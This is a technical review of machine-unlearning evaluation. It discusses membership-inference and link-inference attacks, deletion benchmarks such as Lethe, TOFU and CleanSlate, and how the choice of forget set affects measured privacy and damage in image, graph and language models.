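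A person's exposure after unlearning can also depend on who else asks for deletion. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* with an attack called RULI. They used LiRA to find CIFAR-10 images that are easy to detect before unlearning ("vulnerable") and ones that are hard to detect ("protected").

RULI measures privacy and closeness to retraining separately, while U-LiRA combines them. For privacy, it compares models that unlearned an image with models that were never trained on it but unlearned other images. An outsider faces the same comparison, because the released model has been through unlearning either way. For closeness to retraining, RULI compares the models that unlearned the image with retrained models.

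The table shows the percentage of forgotten images that the privacy attack detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of unseen images. Guessing would detect 1%. GA+ is gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retain set.

| Method | Random set | Vulnerable images alone | Vulnerable images in a mixed set | Protected images in a mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
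| SCRUB | 3 | 5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| NegGrad+ | 4 | 21 | 18.5 | 1.6 |
| GA+ | 7 | 6 | 22.8 | 0 |

With GA+, vulnerable images were nearly four times as easy to detect when the method also had to forget protected images. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging over a batch weakens the updates that the vulnerable images need. If so, this is another reason to split a forget set by memorization, as Zhao and colleagues do. But the mixed set was also twice as large, which could explain some of the difference. NegGrad+ shows no such increase, and the figures come from a single run. In a later test on a vision transformer, mixing made vulnerable images easier to detect after $\ell_1$-sparse but not after SCRUB.

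The choice of images affected detection more than the choice of attack. Over ten runs with SCRUB, U-LiRA detected 1.1% of random images from one class but 8.6% of vulnerable images in a mixed set. RULI detected 1.7% and 11.8%, respectively.

A method can have low detection and still treat unusual data badly. In a related test, Naderloui and colleagues left some vulnerable images in the retain set. The retrained network classified 96% of them correctly, while the networks unlearned with $\ell_1$-sparse and SCRUB classified 45% and 70% correctly. People with unusual data can therefore get worse predictions because someone else asked for deletion.

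### A low average with a few exposed people

An average can hide this risk. In an invented example with detection rates close to those for GA+, 1,000 people have their data deleted, and 40 of them have rare data. The attack detects 1% of the ordinary people and 25% of the rare ones, and it wrongly flags 1% of unseen people in each group. The attacker tests as many unseen people as deleted ones.

| Group | Deleted people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
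|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 960 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 50% |
| Rare | 40 | 10 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 19.6 | 10 | 66% |

When the attack flags someone with rare data, it is almost certainly right. Anyone who can recognize rare data, for example by its area code, can ignore the other flags. The overall figures don't show this risk. Over all 2,000 people, the attack is right 50.5% of the time, which is close to guessing, and its detection rate is only 2%.

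### The privacy onion effect

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, found that deleting the most exposed records and retraining exposes other records. They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how easily LiRA could detect each image, then removed the 5,000 easiest to detect and repeated the process.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack first detected 1.5% of all training images but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain. After the other 5,000 were removed, it detected 0.6% of those 45,000. Removing 5,000 random images or the 5,000 safest ones instead had almost no effect, so the smaller dataset alone didn't explain the increase. Measurement noise and duplicate images didn't explain it either.

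Carlini and colleagues conclude that the most unusual images had been hiding slightly less unusual ones. Deleting one of two similar nightjar images, for example, turns the other into an outlier. The effect is quite local. For ten images that became much more exposed, removing 25 influential images for each one produced more than half of the increase in exposure caused by removing all 5,000.

The onion effect matters for any test that deletes outliers. Carlini and colleagues retrained their networks from scratch, so even perfect unlearning would expose the remaining people. A test of an unlearning method should therefore compare the retained records' exposure after unlearning with their exposure both before deletion and after retraining. Hayes and colleagues deleted random images from one class, so the onion effect probably explains little of the increase in exposure they saw among retained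 images. They suggest that fine-tuning on the retain set makes the network overfit it.

The effect also weakens the case for leaving the model unchanged when someone with ordinary data asks for deletion. An attack that fails on that person's record today may succeed after similar people's records are deleted, and the person's record would still be in the model. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker could request deletions to expose a particular person. A list of vulnerable records is therefore reliable only for the exact dataset used to make it.

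### Do planted records exaggerate the risk?

One objection to these tests is that researchers choose or invent the records most likely to leak. Wei and colleagues accept that planted records can't measure real-world risk, so they added the minority set. The table uses their data to check the objection directly, showing how much higher the Min-K% attack's AUC was on the original model than on the retrained one.

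| Model and detail | Random | Planted | Real minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, phone | 0.137 | 0.183 | 0.162 |
| GPT-2, email domain | 0.210 | 0.295 | 0.301 |
| GPT-2, year | 0.118 | 0.143 | 0.155 |
| Llama-2, phone | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.088 |
| Llama-2, email domain | 0.038 | 0.199 | 0.077 |
| Llama-2, year | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.083 |

The difference was larger for the real minority records than for the random ones in all six cases, and larger than for the planted ones in four. Planting greatly exaggerated the effect only for email domains with Llama-2. These figures don't support a general claim that planted records overstate the risk. However, they measure memorization before unlearning, and the real minority records may differ from the random ones in other ways.

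The objection is stronger when applied to the assumptions about the attacker. U-LiRA and RULI assume an attacker who knows the training and unlearning procedures, has similar data and can train dozens of models. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may be unrealistic in most settings, but argue that privacy is a worst-case property and that testing with a weak attack gives false reassurance. Few attackers could afford to run such an attack on a very large language model.

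A company that promises to remove people's data makes that promise to each person, and a good average doesn't help someone whose record is still detectable. The formal definition of unlearning doesn't average over people either. Random sets also may not represent the people who ask for deletion, since Carlini and colleagues expect those who seem most at risk to be the most likely to ask. Planted and rare records are therefore a fair test of whether the promise holds. Estimating how many people's records remain detectable requires a realistic sample of deletion requests, with results for each person as well as the average.

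## Removing central and peripheral connections from graphs

People may also ask a company to delete a relationship, such as an old friendship on a social network. *Lethe* (D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such requests, with 15 unlearning methods and eight datasets. Earlier studies had mostly deleted connections at random. *Lethe* deletes either the 5% of connections in the busiest parts of the network (central) or the 5% in the quietest (peripheral). With every unlearning method, one attack was much better at recovering the peripheral connections than the central ones. But it did just as well against a model retrained without those connections, so we can learn little about unlearning from its success.

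In this benchmark, a connection is hard to forget if an attacker can still distinguish it from a pair of nodes that were never connected. The ideal attack score is always 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, even if the retrained model scores higher.

### What a graph model learns from a connection

A graph consists of *nodes*, such as people or research papers, and *edges*, the links between them. A graph neural network predicts something about each node, such as a paper's subject. As He, Jia and colleagues (2020) explain in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, each layer of the network updates a node's features by combining them with those of its neighbours. Linked nodes therefore tend to get similar predictions. With two layers, a node's prediction also depends on its neighbours' neighbours.

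An edge carries information whenever the model makes a prediction, and during training it also influences the weights, which all nodes share. Deleting the edge from the stored graph stops the first effect but not the second. Cheng, Dasoulas and colleagues (2023) warn in *GNNDelete* that the deleted edge can also leave traces in predictions for nearby nodes, because the model builds each node's representation from its neighbourhood.

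Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Unlink to Unlearn* that deleting a few edges may hardly change a model's weights. They removed the edges to be forgotten, left the weights alone and got predictions close to a retrained model's.

### Scoring edges by walk centrality

D'Angelo and colleagues rank edges by how much information flows around them. For a network with $k$ layers, the score is

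$$C(i,j) = r_0(i)\,r_{k-1}(j) + r_1(i)\,r_{k-2}(j) + \dots + r_{k-1}(i)\,r_0(j).$$

Here $r_t(i)$ is the sum of row $i$ of the matrix $\hat{A}^t$, so $r_0(i)$ is 1. The matrix $\hat{A}$ holds the weights that a graph convolutional network (GCN), the most common type of graph neural network, uses to combine neighbours. Its entry for neighbours $i$ and $j$, which have $d_i$ and $d_j$ edges, is $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$. Each node also counts as its own neighbour. In each product, the first factor measures how much signal reaches $i$ in a given number of steps, and the second measures how much spreads from $j$ in the remaining steps. With two layers, the score is $r_1(i) + r_1(j)$, the sum of all entries in the two nodes' rows of $\hat{A}$.

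In an invented network of ten people, Hana is friends with Carl and with six people who know nobody else. Carl is also friends with Ana and Ben, who are friends with each other. The row sums are 1.802 for Hana, 1.004 for Carl, 0.955 each for Ana and Ben, and 0.750 for each of the six.

| Edge | Walk centrality | Another route between the two people? |
|---|---|---|
| Hana–Carl | 2.81 | No |
| Hana–any of the six | 2.55 | No |
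| Carl–Ana, Carl–Ben | 1.96 | Yes |
| Ana–Ben | 1.91 | Yes, through Carl |

D'Angelo and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that an edge is redundant, because an edge in a busy area contributes only a small share of the signal. But high-scoring edges aren't always redundant. In the example, the highest-scoring edges are the only routes between their endpoints.

Measurements on three real graphs support their interpretation better. Removing a low-centrality edge typically moved its endpoints' representations five to seven times as far as removing a high-centrality one. Walk centrality had a correlation of about −0.99 with the increase in training loss after removal, even though its formula ignores the labels.

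### Two attacks on deleted edges

The attacker in Lethe has the unlearned model and the retained graph, and tries to distinguish deleted edges from random pairs of nodes that were never linked. The AUC measures how well the attack scores separate these two groups.

He and colleagues' *link stealing* attack compares a model's predictions for two nodes to infer whether they are linked. *LinkTeller* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) instead alters one node's features slightly and measures how much the other's output changes. Wu and colleagues prove that in a GCN with $k$ layers, nodes more than $k$ steps apart have no influence on each other.

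### The attack works equally well after retraining

The table gives LinkTeller's AUC for GCNs on two citation graphs, DBLP and arXiv. Each forget set contains 5% of the edges. The "community" and "oldest" columns show the more realistic requests. UNSIR damages the model with noise and then repairs it by training on the retained data.

| Method | DBLP, low | DBLP, high | DBLP, community | arXiv, low | arXiv, high | arXiv, oldest |
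|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.748 | 0.454 | 0.679 | 0.791 | 0.636 | 0.718 |
| Retrained | 0.749 | 0.459 | 0.677 | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.719 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.748 | 0.472 | 0.676 | 0.768 | 0.619 | 0.718 |
| NegGrad | 0.779 | 0.449 | 0.670 | 0.767 | 0.628 | 0.715 |
| SCRUB | 0.747 | 0.457 | 0.677 | 0.766 | 0.625 | 0.719 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.749 | 0.457 | 0.677 | 0.768 | 0.628 | 0.714 |
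| UNSIR | 0.757 | 0.463 | 0.672 | 0.768 | 0.626 | 0.715 |
| SalUn | 0.755 | 0.448 | 0.666 | – | – | – |
| GNNDelete | 0.663 | 0.433 | 0.398 | – | – | – |

The main benchmark also covers Flickr and two graphs of Amazon products bought together, Photos and Computers. D'Angelo and colleagues report AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.85 on low-centrality edges for every method, except on Flickr. On high-centrality edges, every method tested on GCNs scored between 0.34 and 0.64. The low-centrality score was higher in all of the paired comparisons, of which there were 138, judging by their test statistic. However, the pairs are far from independent, because most methods barely change the score.

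D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that no method protects low-centrality edges. But on DBLP the attack has an AUC of 0.749 even against the retrained model, which never saw those edges, so it can't be detecting memorization of them. If the original model is left unchanged, the attack's AUC differs from its AUC against the retrained model by only 0.001 on the low-centrality set and 0.005 on the high-centrality set.

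The retained graph probably explains most of the attack's success. If Ana and Ben are both connected to Carl, deleting the edge between Ana and Ben leaves them two steps apart, so each still influences the other in a two-layer network. Most random pairs in a large sparse graph are further apart and have no influence on each other. If half of the deleted edges leave a two-step path, and none of the random pairs have one, the AUC is 0.75 for any model that uses the graph normally. These paths also carry less influence between nodes with many neighbours, because a GCN gives each neighbour less weight as the number of neighbours grows. This would lower the scores for high-centrality edges.

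Link stealing has a similar problem. Ding, Duan and colleagues (2023) found in *VertexSerum* that about 80% of linked pairs of nodes in their graphs belonged to the same class, compared with about 20% of unlinked pairs. An attack can therefore do well just by recognizing that two nodes belong to the same class. On the Amazon photo graph, the attack's AUC fell from 0.919 over all pairs to 0.813 over pairs within one class.

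D'Angelo and colleagues chose random unlinked pairs to avoid a bias in the other direction, because pairs with many shared neighbours would get unusually high scores. A fairer control would match each deleted edge with an unlinked pair that has a similar number of shared neighbours and similar degrees.

An AUC far below 0.5 also leaves edges exposed, because an attacker can reverse every guess. On Flickr, with a simpler linear network, the original model's AUC on high-centrality edges was 0.082, which becomes 0.918 when the guesses are reversed. Such a low score is puzzling, because most random pairs on a sparse graph should have no influence on each other.

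### Why accuracy and the membership test miss the difference

Test accuracy hardly depends on which edges are missing. In the community experiments on DBLP, accuracy was 88.0% in the low-centrality setting and 88.7% in the high-centrality setting. The network can often classify a paper by its words, so it doesn't need many of the citations. In the main benchmark, retraining without half the edges lowered DBLP accuracy only from 82.5% to 82.3%.

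The membership test also gave nearly the same score for both sets on DBLP, 0.516 and 0.513. The test compares the model's loss on test nodes with its loss on all nodes close enough to a deleted edge to be affected by it, rather than examining edges directly. On Cora, a small citation graph, deleting a random 5% of edges affects 85% of the nodes, so the test compares the test nodes with an average over most of the graph, which hides any trace of a particular edge.

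LinkTeller scores one pair of nodes at a time, and each score depends directly on the paths around that pair. The scores are therefore sensitive to the choice of edges, even when unlearning has changed nothing.

Link stealing separates the methods better. On high-centrality edges in Photos, its AUC was 0.639 for the original model, 0.635 for the retrained one and 0.867 after UNSIR. UNSIR made the deleted edges easier to recognize and lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Certified methods didn't reliably lower the attack scores. They aim to match retraining, so their attack scores should match the retrained model's, though D'Angelo and colleagues treat the result as a weakness.

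### Random edges and the method that damages the model

D'Angelo and colleagues don't report link-attack scores for random forget sets. Tan and colleagues deleted a random 5% of edges, but they used a different membership attack and trained their networks to predict links. The table averages their results over four datasets and three types of network. Their method, UtU, only removes the edges from the graph, while GIF estimates how the weights would change without those edges.

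| Method | Attack AUC | Average gap to retraining | Link prediction AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.582 | 0 points | 0.96 |
| UtU | 0.566 | 3.0 points | 0.96 |
| GIF | 0.538 | 4.8 points | 0.82 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.515 | 7.9 points | 0.64 |
| GNNDelete | 0.637 | 8.3 points | 0.91 |

The gaps here are averages of absolute differences, so they are larger than the averages Tan and colleagues published, in which positive and negative differences cancel out. Gradient ascent comes closest to the ideal of 0.5 but ruins the model. *CUNO* (2026) reports a similar result for deleting nodes, where gradient ascent had the highest raw forgetting score but performance on other data collapsed.

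In Lethe, UtU's attack scores are identical to the original model's on all five main datasets. This is expected, because the attacks run every model on the retained graph, and using that graph is the only change UtU makes.

GNNDelete does the most damage in Lethe. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a trainable layer that changes the representations of nodes near the deleted edges. Training makes the endpoints of a deleted edge look like a random pair of nodes. Tan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target, because two people who were once friends usually have more in common than two strangers. In one of their tests, GNNDelete lowered the predicted probability of 92.4% of the retained edges after unlearning only 5% of the edges.

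In Lethe, using GNNDelete to forget high-centrality edges reduced accuracy from 90.8% to 34.6% on Photos and from 53.1% to 22.6% on arXiv. Its link-stealing score on Photos was 0.530, the closest to the ideal of any GCN method, so a ranking based only on that attack would have put GNNDelete first despite its loss of accuracy.

### Requests chosen by community and by time

To imitate real deletion requests, D'Angelo and colleagues again deleted 5% of the edges each time, choosing edges within one research community on DBLP and the oldest citations on arXiv. LinkTeller's score for both requests fell between the low- and high-centrality scores for every model except GNNDelete, whose community score of 0.398 was below both.

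On the other measures, the community set's results did not fall between those of the two extreme sets. On DBLP, accuracy on the forget set was 85.5% for the community set, compared with 89.0% and 89.6% for the extreme sets. The community set's test accuracy and membership score were also slightly lower than those of both extreme sets, on DBLP and on arXiv.

D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that their two settings act as bounds on difficulty. For LinkTeller, there is a good reason to expect this. If $a_e$ is the share of random unlinked pairs that score lower than edge $e$, counting ties as half, the AUC for a forget set $S$ is an average:

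$$\text{AUC}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{e \in S} a_e.$$

If $a_e$ always fell as centrality rose and didn't depend on the other deletions, every set of edges of the same size would score between the most central set and the most peripheral set, but neither condition is guaranteed.

Edges with similar centrality can differ in whether their removal leaves another path between their endpoints. Wu and colleagues' original tests, on edges still in the graph, show that results from the two ends of a ranking may not bound the results for other selections. On a graph of protein interactions, 98.7% of their attack's guesses were right for low-degree nodes and 98.0% for high-degree nodes, but only 89.5% for nodes of any degree.

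The effect of deleting an edge can also depend on which other edges are deleted. Deleting only the edge between Ana and Ben leaves the route between them through Carl, but deleting all the friendships among the three removes it. A request from a whole community could therefore score lower than its edges would if deleted separately, and perhaps lower than the high-centrality set.

The range between the extremes can also be narrow. When D'Angelo and colleagues trained the networks to predict links, LinkTeller's average scores on DBLP were 0.741 for low-centrality edges and 0.713 for high-centrality ones, so a small change could move a realistic forget set's score outside that range. A new attack could also rank the edges differently. *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), for example, studies attacks designed to reconstruct deleted edges from an unlearned model.

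The evidence for the bounds is also limited. The table has many rows, but almost all the models behave like the original one, so it effectively tests only two requests on two citation graphs. The two extremes are useful for stress-testing a method against LinkTeller but can't replace tests on realistic requests.

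## Deletion requests that do not match what the model has learned

Even Lethe's more realistic requests listed only edges that were in the training graph. Every other forget set so far has also contained only training data, because someone with access to that data picked the examples. People who ask a company to delete their data normally can't see the training data or tell what the model has learned from it. They may leave out facts that the model has learned and include facts it was never trained on.

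In this literature, "forget set" means whatever text the unlearning method receives, even if the model never trained on some of it. A mismatch between the request and what the model has learned can do a lot of harm. In one test, adding never-learned facts to a request badly damaged the model's other answers while removing hardly any more of what it had learned. In another, unlearning aimed at 50 songs and books suppressed other works about as much as those 50.

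### Benchmarks that teach the facts first

The TOFU benchmark avoids this mismatch by using 200 invented authors. No model can have learned about them from the web, so researchers first fine-tune a model on the benchmark's 4,000 questions and answers. They then use an unlearning method to remove some of the authors, often a tenth of them, and check for damage with questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general. Researchers also fine-tune the model before unlearning in MUSE, a benchmark built from Harry Potter books and news articles. WMDP has no fine-tuning step before unlearning because it targets hazardous knowledge that models already have.

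Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in the survey *SoK*, point out that freshly taught facts are more separate from everything else in the model, and so easier to control, than facts from its original training. Models also tend to lose recently learned facts during any further training, so some of the forgetting may have little to do with the unlearning method. Ren and colleagues also ask what a real user should submit in a deletion request, since a concept is too vague and documents vary in quality. They looked for a commercial product that offered unlearning, to see how it handled this, but found none.

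One option is to let people submit evidence, such as recent photographs of themselves, and have the company work out which training examples to remove. D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo (2025), in *The forget-set identification problem*, turn this step into an optimization problem. Let $U$ be the unwanted inputs, $W$ the inputs on which the model should stay the same, $M_D$ the original model and $M_{D \setminus S}$ the model retrained without the forget set $S$. The task is to find

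$$\max_{S \subseteq D}\ \sigma(M_D, M_{D \setminus S}, W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |M_{D \setminus S}(u) - M_D(u)| \ge T \ \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how similar the two models' outputs are on $W$, and $T$ is the smallest change that counts as forgetting. For a classifier, the predicted class has to change. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. The practical version estimates the influence of each training example, then searches for examples that affect all the unwanted inputs and as few of the wanted ones as possible.

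The constraint suits an artist who wants a model to stop imitating a style, but it is poorly suited to ordinary personal data. Retraining without one person's photographs usually leaves the model's answer for a typical face unchanged. Changing that answer would also require deleting other people's photographs.

### Asking for too little and too much

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested both kinds of mismatch on TOFU. They chose 20 authors and split 15 questions about each into three groups of five. The model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, learned the answers to two of the groups, along with all 20 answers for each of the other 180 authors. One deletion request covered only one of the two learned groups. A broader request also included the third group, whose answers the model had never been trained on.

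Plain gradient ascent ran for 60 steps on each request. The table shows the average probability the model assigned to the correct answers.

| Answers | Before unlearning | Request with learned facts only | Request with never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retained (other authors) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

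Adding never-learned facts to the deletion request barely changed how much the model forgot of the requested ones, but it damaged the retained answers much more. It also made the unlearning less selective, as retained answers ended up 0.346 more probable than requested ones with the narrower request but only 0.120 more probable with the broader one. Much of the apparent forgetting with the broader request was therefore general damage.

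Kim and colleagues also measured how much of each reference answer the model reproduced in its written answers, and the damage looks smaller on this measure. For retained authors, the score fell from 0.991 to 0.640 with the narrower request and to 0.609 with the broader one. Including never-learned facts in the request mostly reduced the model's confidence in its remaining answers.

Scores on the omitted facts about the 20 authors fell almost exactly as much as scores on facts about the other 180. Unlearning five facts about a person therefore gave no extra protection to the five that the person forgot to mention. Kim and colleagues count this as a privacy failure, and for the requester it is. But a model retrained on everything except the requested facts would still know the omitted ones, so by that standard the fault lies in the request. Under either standard, an unlearning method should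 ignore requested facts that the model never learned, because retraining without them changes nothing.

### Why never-learned facts do so much damage

Kim and colleagues explain the damage with a first-order approximation. Gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta g_F$, where $g_F$ is the gradient of the average loss on the forget set $F$. If $g_X$ is the gradient of the loss on some other set of questions $X$, one step changes the loss on $X$ by about

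$$\Delta L(X) \approx \eta\, \langle g_F, g_X \rangle.$$

The inner product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, in which case the step also makes the model worse on $X$. It is near zero when the directions are unrelated.

Half of the broader request consists of learned facts and half of never-learned ones, so $g_F$ is the average of their gradients. The loss on the retained answers therefore rises by about

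$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{\text{learned}}, g_{\text{retained}} \rangle + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{\text{never}}, g_{\text{retained}} \rangle.$$

If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the two inner products are 0.2 and 2.0, a request with only learned facts raises the retained loss by 0.02, and the mixed request raises it by 0.11. In the experiment, the second inner product was much larger than the first throughout the 60 steps.

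Kim and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the gradients. The gradient for a learned fact falls mostly on weights specific to that fact, while a never-learned fact has no such weights and its gradient overlaps with the gradients for everything else. The size of the gradients probably matters too. When a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.005 when $p = 0.995$ and 0.9 when $p = 0.1$. Early in unlearning, a never-learned answer can therefore change the weights far more than an answer the model has memorized.

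The approximation covers only one small step at a time, and Kim and colleagues recalculated it at every step instead of using it to predict the final result.

### Asking the model what it knows

Their remedy, called CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's own answers. It works in several stages:

1. Someone enters a person's name and asks the model five times to list everything it can recall about them.
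2. A second language model, GPT-4o, breaks the lists into single facts, such as a person, the relation "birth city" and the value "Taipei".
3. Where a fact leads to another, CONFS asks a follow-up question. If the model names a book, for example, the follow-up might ask when it came out.
4. GPT-4o turns each fact into a question and answer.
5. The original model answers each question five more times, and CONFS drops the questions on which its answers are inconsistent.

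The process takes about four minutes per person. It keeps wrong answers that the model gives consistently, because users would still see them. CONFS is therefore meant to remove a behaviour, whatever data produced it.

The table compares CONFS with two simpler ways of generating a forget set for the same 20 authors, using TOFU's own 400 questions as the correct list. The first method prompts a model to recall questions and answers freely. The second follows RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people that has the model generate text about each one.

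| Forget set | Questions | Correct facts it covers | Questions that match a correct fact | Rise in loss on retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% | 3.53 |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% | 0.11 |

The damage rose with the share of never-learned facts rather than the number of questions, as expected from the gradient argument, although this result comes from only three forget sets. CONFS still missed most of the facts by this count, but the count is strict. An answer that states both a name and a birthplace counts as missed if CONFS covers them in separate questions. More than half of the missed answers had at least one fact in the CONFS set.

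However, a mismatch can't be the only cause of damage. Kim and colleagues applied gradient ascent to TOFU's own forget set, which matches the model's knowledge almost perfectly, and the probability of the retained answers ended at 0.331. With CONFS, it ended at 0.621. The probability of the answers to be forgotten ended at 0.303 with TOFU's set and 0.372 with CONFS, so using CONFS led to slightly less forgetting but far less damage. If matching were all that mattered, TOFU's set should have caused less damage. It did with GradDiff, which also trains on retained data, where the retained answers ended at 0.843 with TOFU's set and 0.781 with CONFS. The two sets also differ in the number of questions and the length of the answers, and either could affect how much gradient ascent changes the model.

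The advantage was also smaller for real people. On ten public figures from RWKU, replacing the benchmark's forget set with CONFS barely changed the results of gradient ascent or NPO. The replacement clearly helped only when the method trained the model to refuse questions.

### Songs and books have no complete list of copies

The lyrics of a famous song can appear in thousands of documents, and a model may have learned them from any of these. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a computer program, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. In one training corpus, matching passages of at least five consecutive words covered 94% of the song.

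A song's lyrics can also overlap with text older than the song. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd appears, in runs of at least seven words, in a corpus that predates the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Searching for a song's lyrics can therefore return documents unrelated to the song.

Jha and colleagues built the CleanSlate benchmark to test how well a company could choose a forget set in this situation. The benchmark contains 4,616 songs from the US charts and 50 books. The goal is to stop a model from reproducing the requested works word for word without removing facts about them or its ability to reproduce other works.

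They slide a window over each work, ten characters at a time. Each window has a prefix $x$ of 100 characters and a suffix $z$ of the next 100. The model's probability of continuing the prefix with exactly that suffix is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{|z|} p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}),$$

where $z_t$ is the suffix's $t$-th token. A passage is *extractable* if $p_z$ is at least 0.001, so that someone who sampled 1,000 continuations could expect at least one perfect copy on average. A suffix of 25 tokens passes if the model gives each correct token a probability of 76%, because $0.76^{25}$ is just above 0.001.

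For each model, Jha and colleagues made a deletion request of 50 works, chosen from those with at least 5% of their passages extractable (only 38 works qualified for one model). They measured success by the percentage drop in the number of extractable passages. The ideal is a 100% drop for the requested works and no drop for the others.

This is an absolute score, and a model retrained without the requested works might not reach the ideal. Two of the models gave high probabilities to parts of the repetitive chorus of "Drive", another song by The Weeknd, but they can't have memorized it from the song itself because their training data predates its release.

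### Other works suffer as much as the requested ones

The simplest way to build a forget set is to search the training data for the requested works. The table shows the results of building the forget set with a standard keyword search and then unlearning it with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. In the last two columns, the forget set is instead the passages that the test uses to score the requested works.

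| Model | Keyword search: requested works | Keyword search: other works | Test passages: requested works | Test passages: other works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B | 43.1% | 30.8% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.3% | 38.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 51.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Nemotron-9B | 14.6% | 14.9% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 2.1% | 100.0% | 82.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.0% | 2.9% | 100.0% | 72.2% |
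| Average | 21.4% | 23.4% | 99.4% | 86.3% |

With keyword search, extractable passages fell slightly less for the requested works than for the others. Searching a different corpus or looking for exact matches gave almost the same averages. OLMo-3-32B was the only model whose extractable passages fell clearly more for the requested works than for the others in every search.

The two percentages for Llama may not be quite comparable, which might explain why its result looks perverse. Before unlearning, 7% of the passages in its requested works were extractable, compared with 0.3% in the others, so the requested works were probably more strongly memorized. A passage with a probability of 0.002 only has to become half as likely to drop below the threshold, while one with a probability of 0.5 has to become 500 times less likely. If unlearning weakened memorized text in general, it could therefore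 push a larger share of the other works' passages below the threshold.

Using the test passages themselves as the data to forget removed nearly everything that was requested, but also most of the rest. Some models lost other abilities too. Llama's score on difficult reasoning tasks fell by 37.6 points, and Qwen's accuracy on factual questions about the songs and books fell by 21.9 points, from about 35%. So even someone who knew exactly which passages to suppress couldn't use SimNPO to suppress only those.

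The two kinds of forget set also differ in size. For OLMo-3-32B, the search produced 2,737 passages, while the test set had 67,323. Because the number of passes through the data was fixed, the larger set led to about 25 times as many updates. Some of the difference between the two halves of the table must come from this extra training.

### The same forget set with three methods

Jha and colleagues then repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B with two more methods. UNDIAL trains the model to match a frozen copy of itself in which the score for each correct token has been lowered. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random direction. "Abilities" is the average change, in percentage points, across six general tests.

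| Method | Search: requested | Search: other | Search: abilities | Test passages: requested | Test passages: other | Test passages: abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

UNDIAL removed almost everything with the searched forget sets, which had hardly any effect with SimNPO. However, UNDIAL made two passes through the data and SimNPO made one. UNDIAL's results were also nearly the same whichever forget set it received.

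In the table, RMU removed three times as much as SimNPO with the searched sets but a third less with the test passages. Its lead on the searched sets comes entirely from Llama, where it removed 97% of the requested passages and lowered the model's abilities by 38.5 points. It had almost no effect on the other two models. A study that reported only the average drop for requested works would have ranked RMU above SimNPO on the searched sets because of the one model that RMU severely damaged.

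No method spared the other works, but the setup made this result likely. All three methods used Wikipedia text as the data to protect, and nothing in it resembles a song. Ren and colleagues note that unlearning does less damage when the protected data resemble the forget set. Protecting a sample of other songs might have made the unlearning more selective.

### A random 5% of the forget set can be enough

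The choice of forget set makes little difference to UNDIAL, which resembles an earlier result. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* that a small random part of a forget set often works as well as all of it. This "coreset" is a set of texts sufficient for unlearning, whereas Fan and colleagues had looked for images that a network could be trained without.

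The table shows the percentage of WMDP's multiple-choice questions that the model got wrong. Guessing would get 75% wrong, so that is the target.

| Method and topic | No unlearning | Full forget set | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biosecurity | 35.4 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
| NPO, biosecurity | 35.4 | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 55.5 | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 55.5 | 68.2 | 67.2 |

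Scores on a broad general-knowledge exam differed by less than two points between the full set and the random 5%. The effect also appeared on MUSE. Any gains from three more elaborate ways of choosing the 5%, including picking the most memorized texts, were no larger than the differences between random samples.

The smaller sets need more passes. With RMU, 1% of the biosecurity texts took over 70 passes to match one pass through the full set. That is at least 70% as much training, so a small forget set reduces the data needed more than the computing time.

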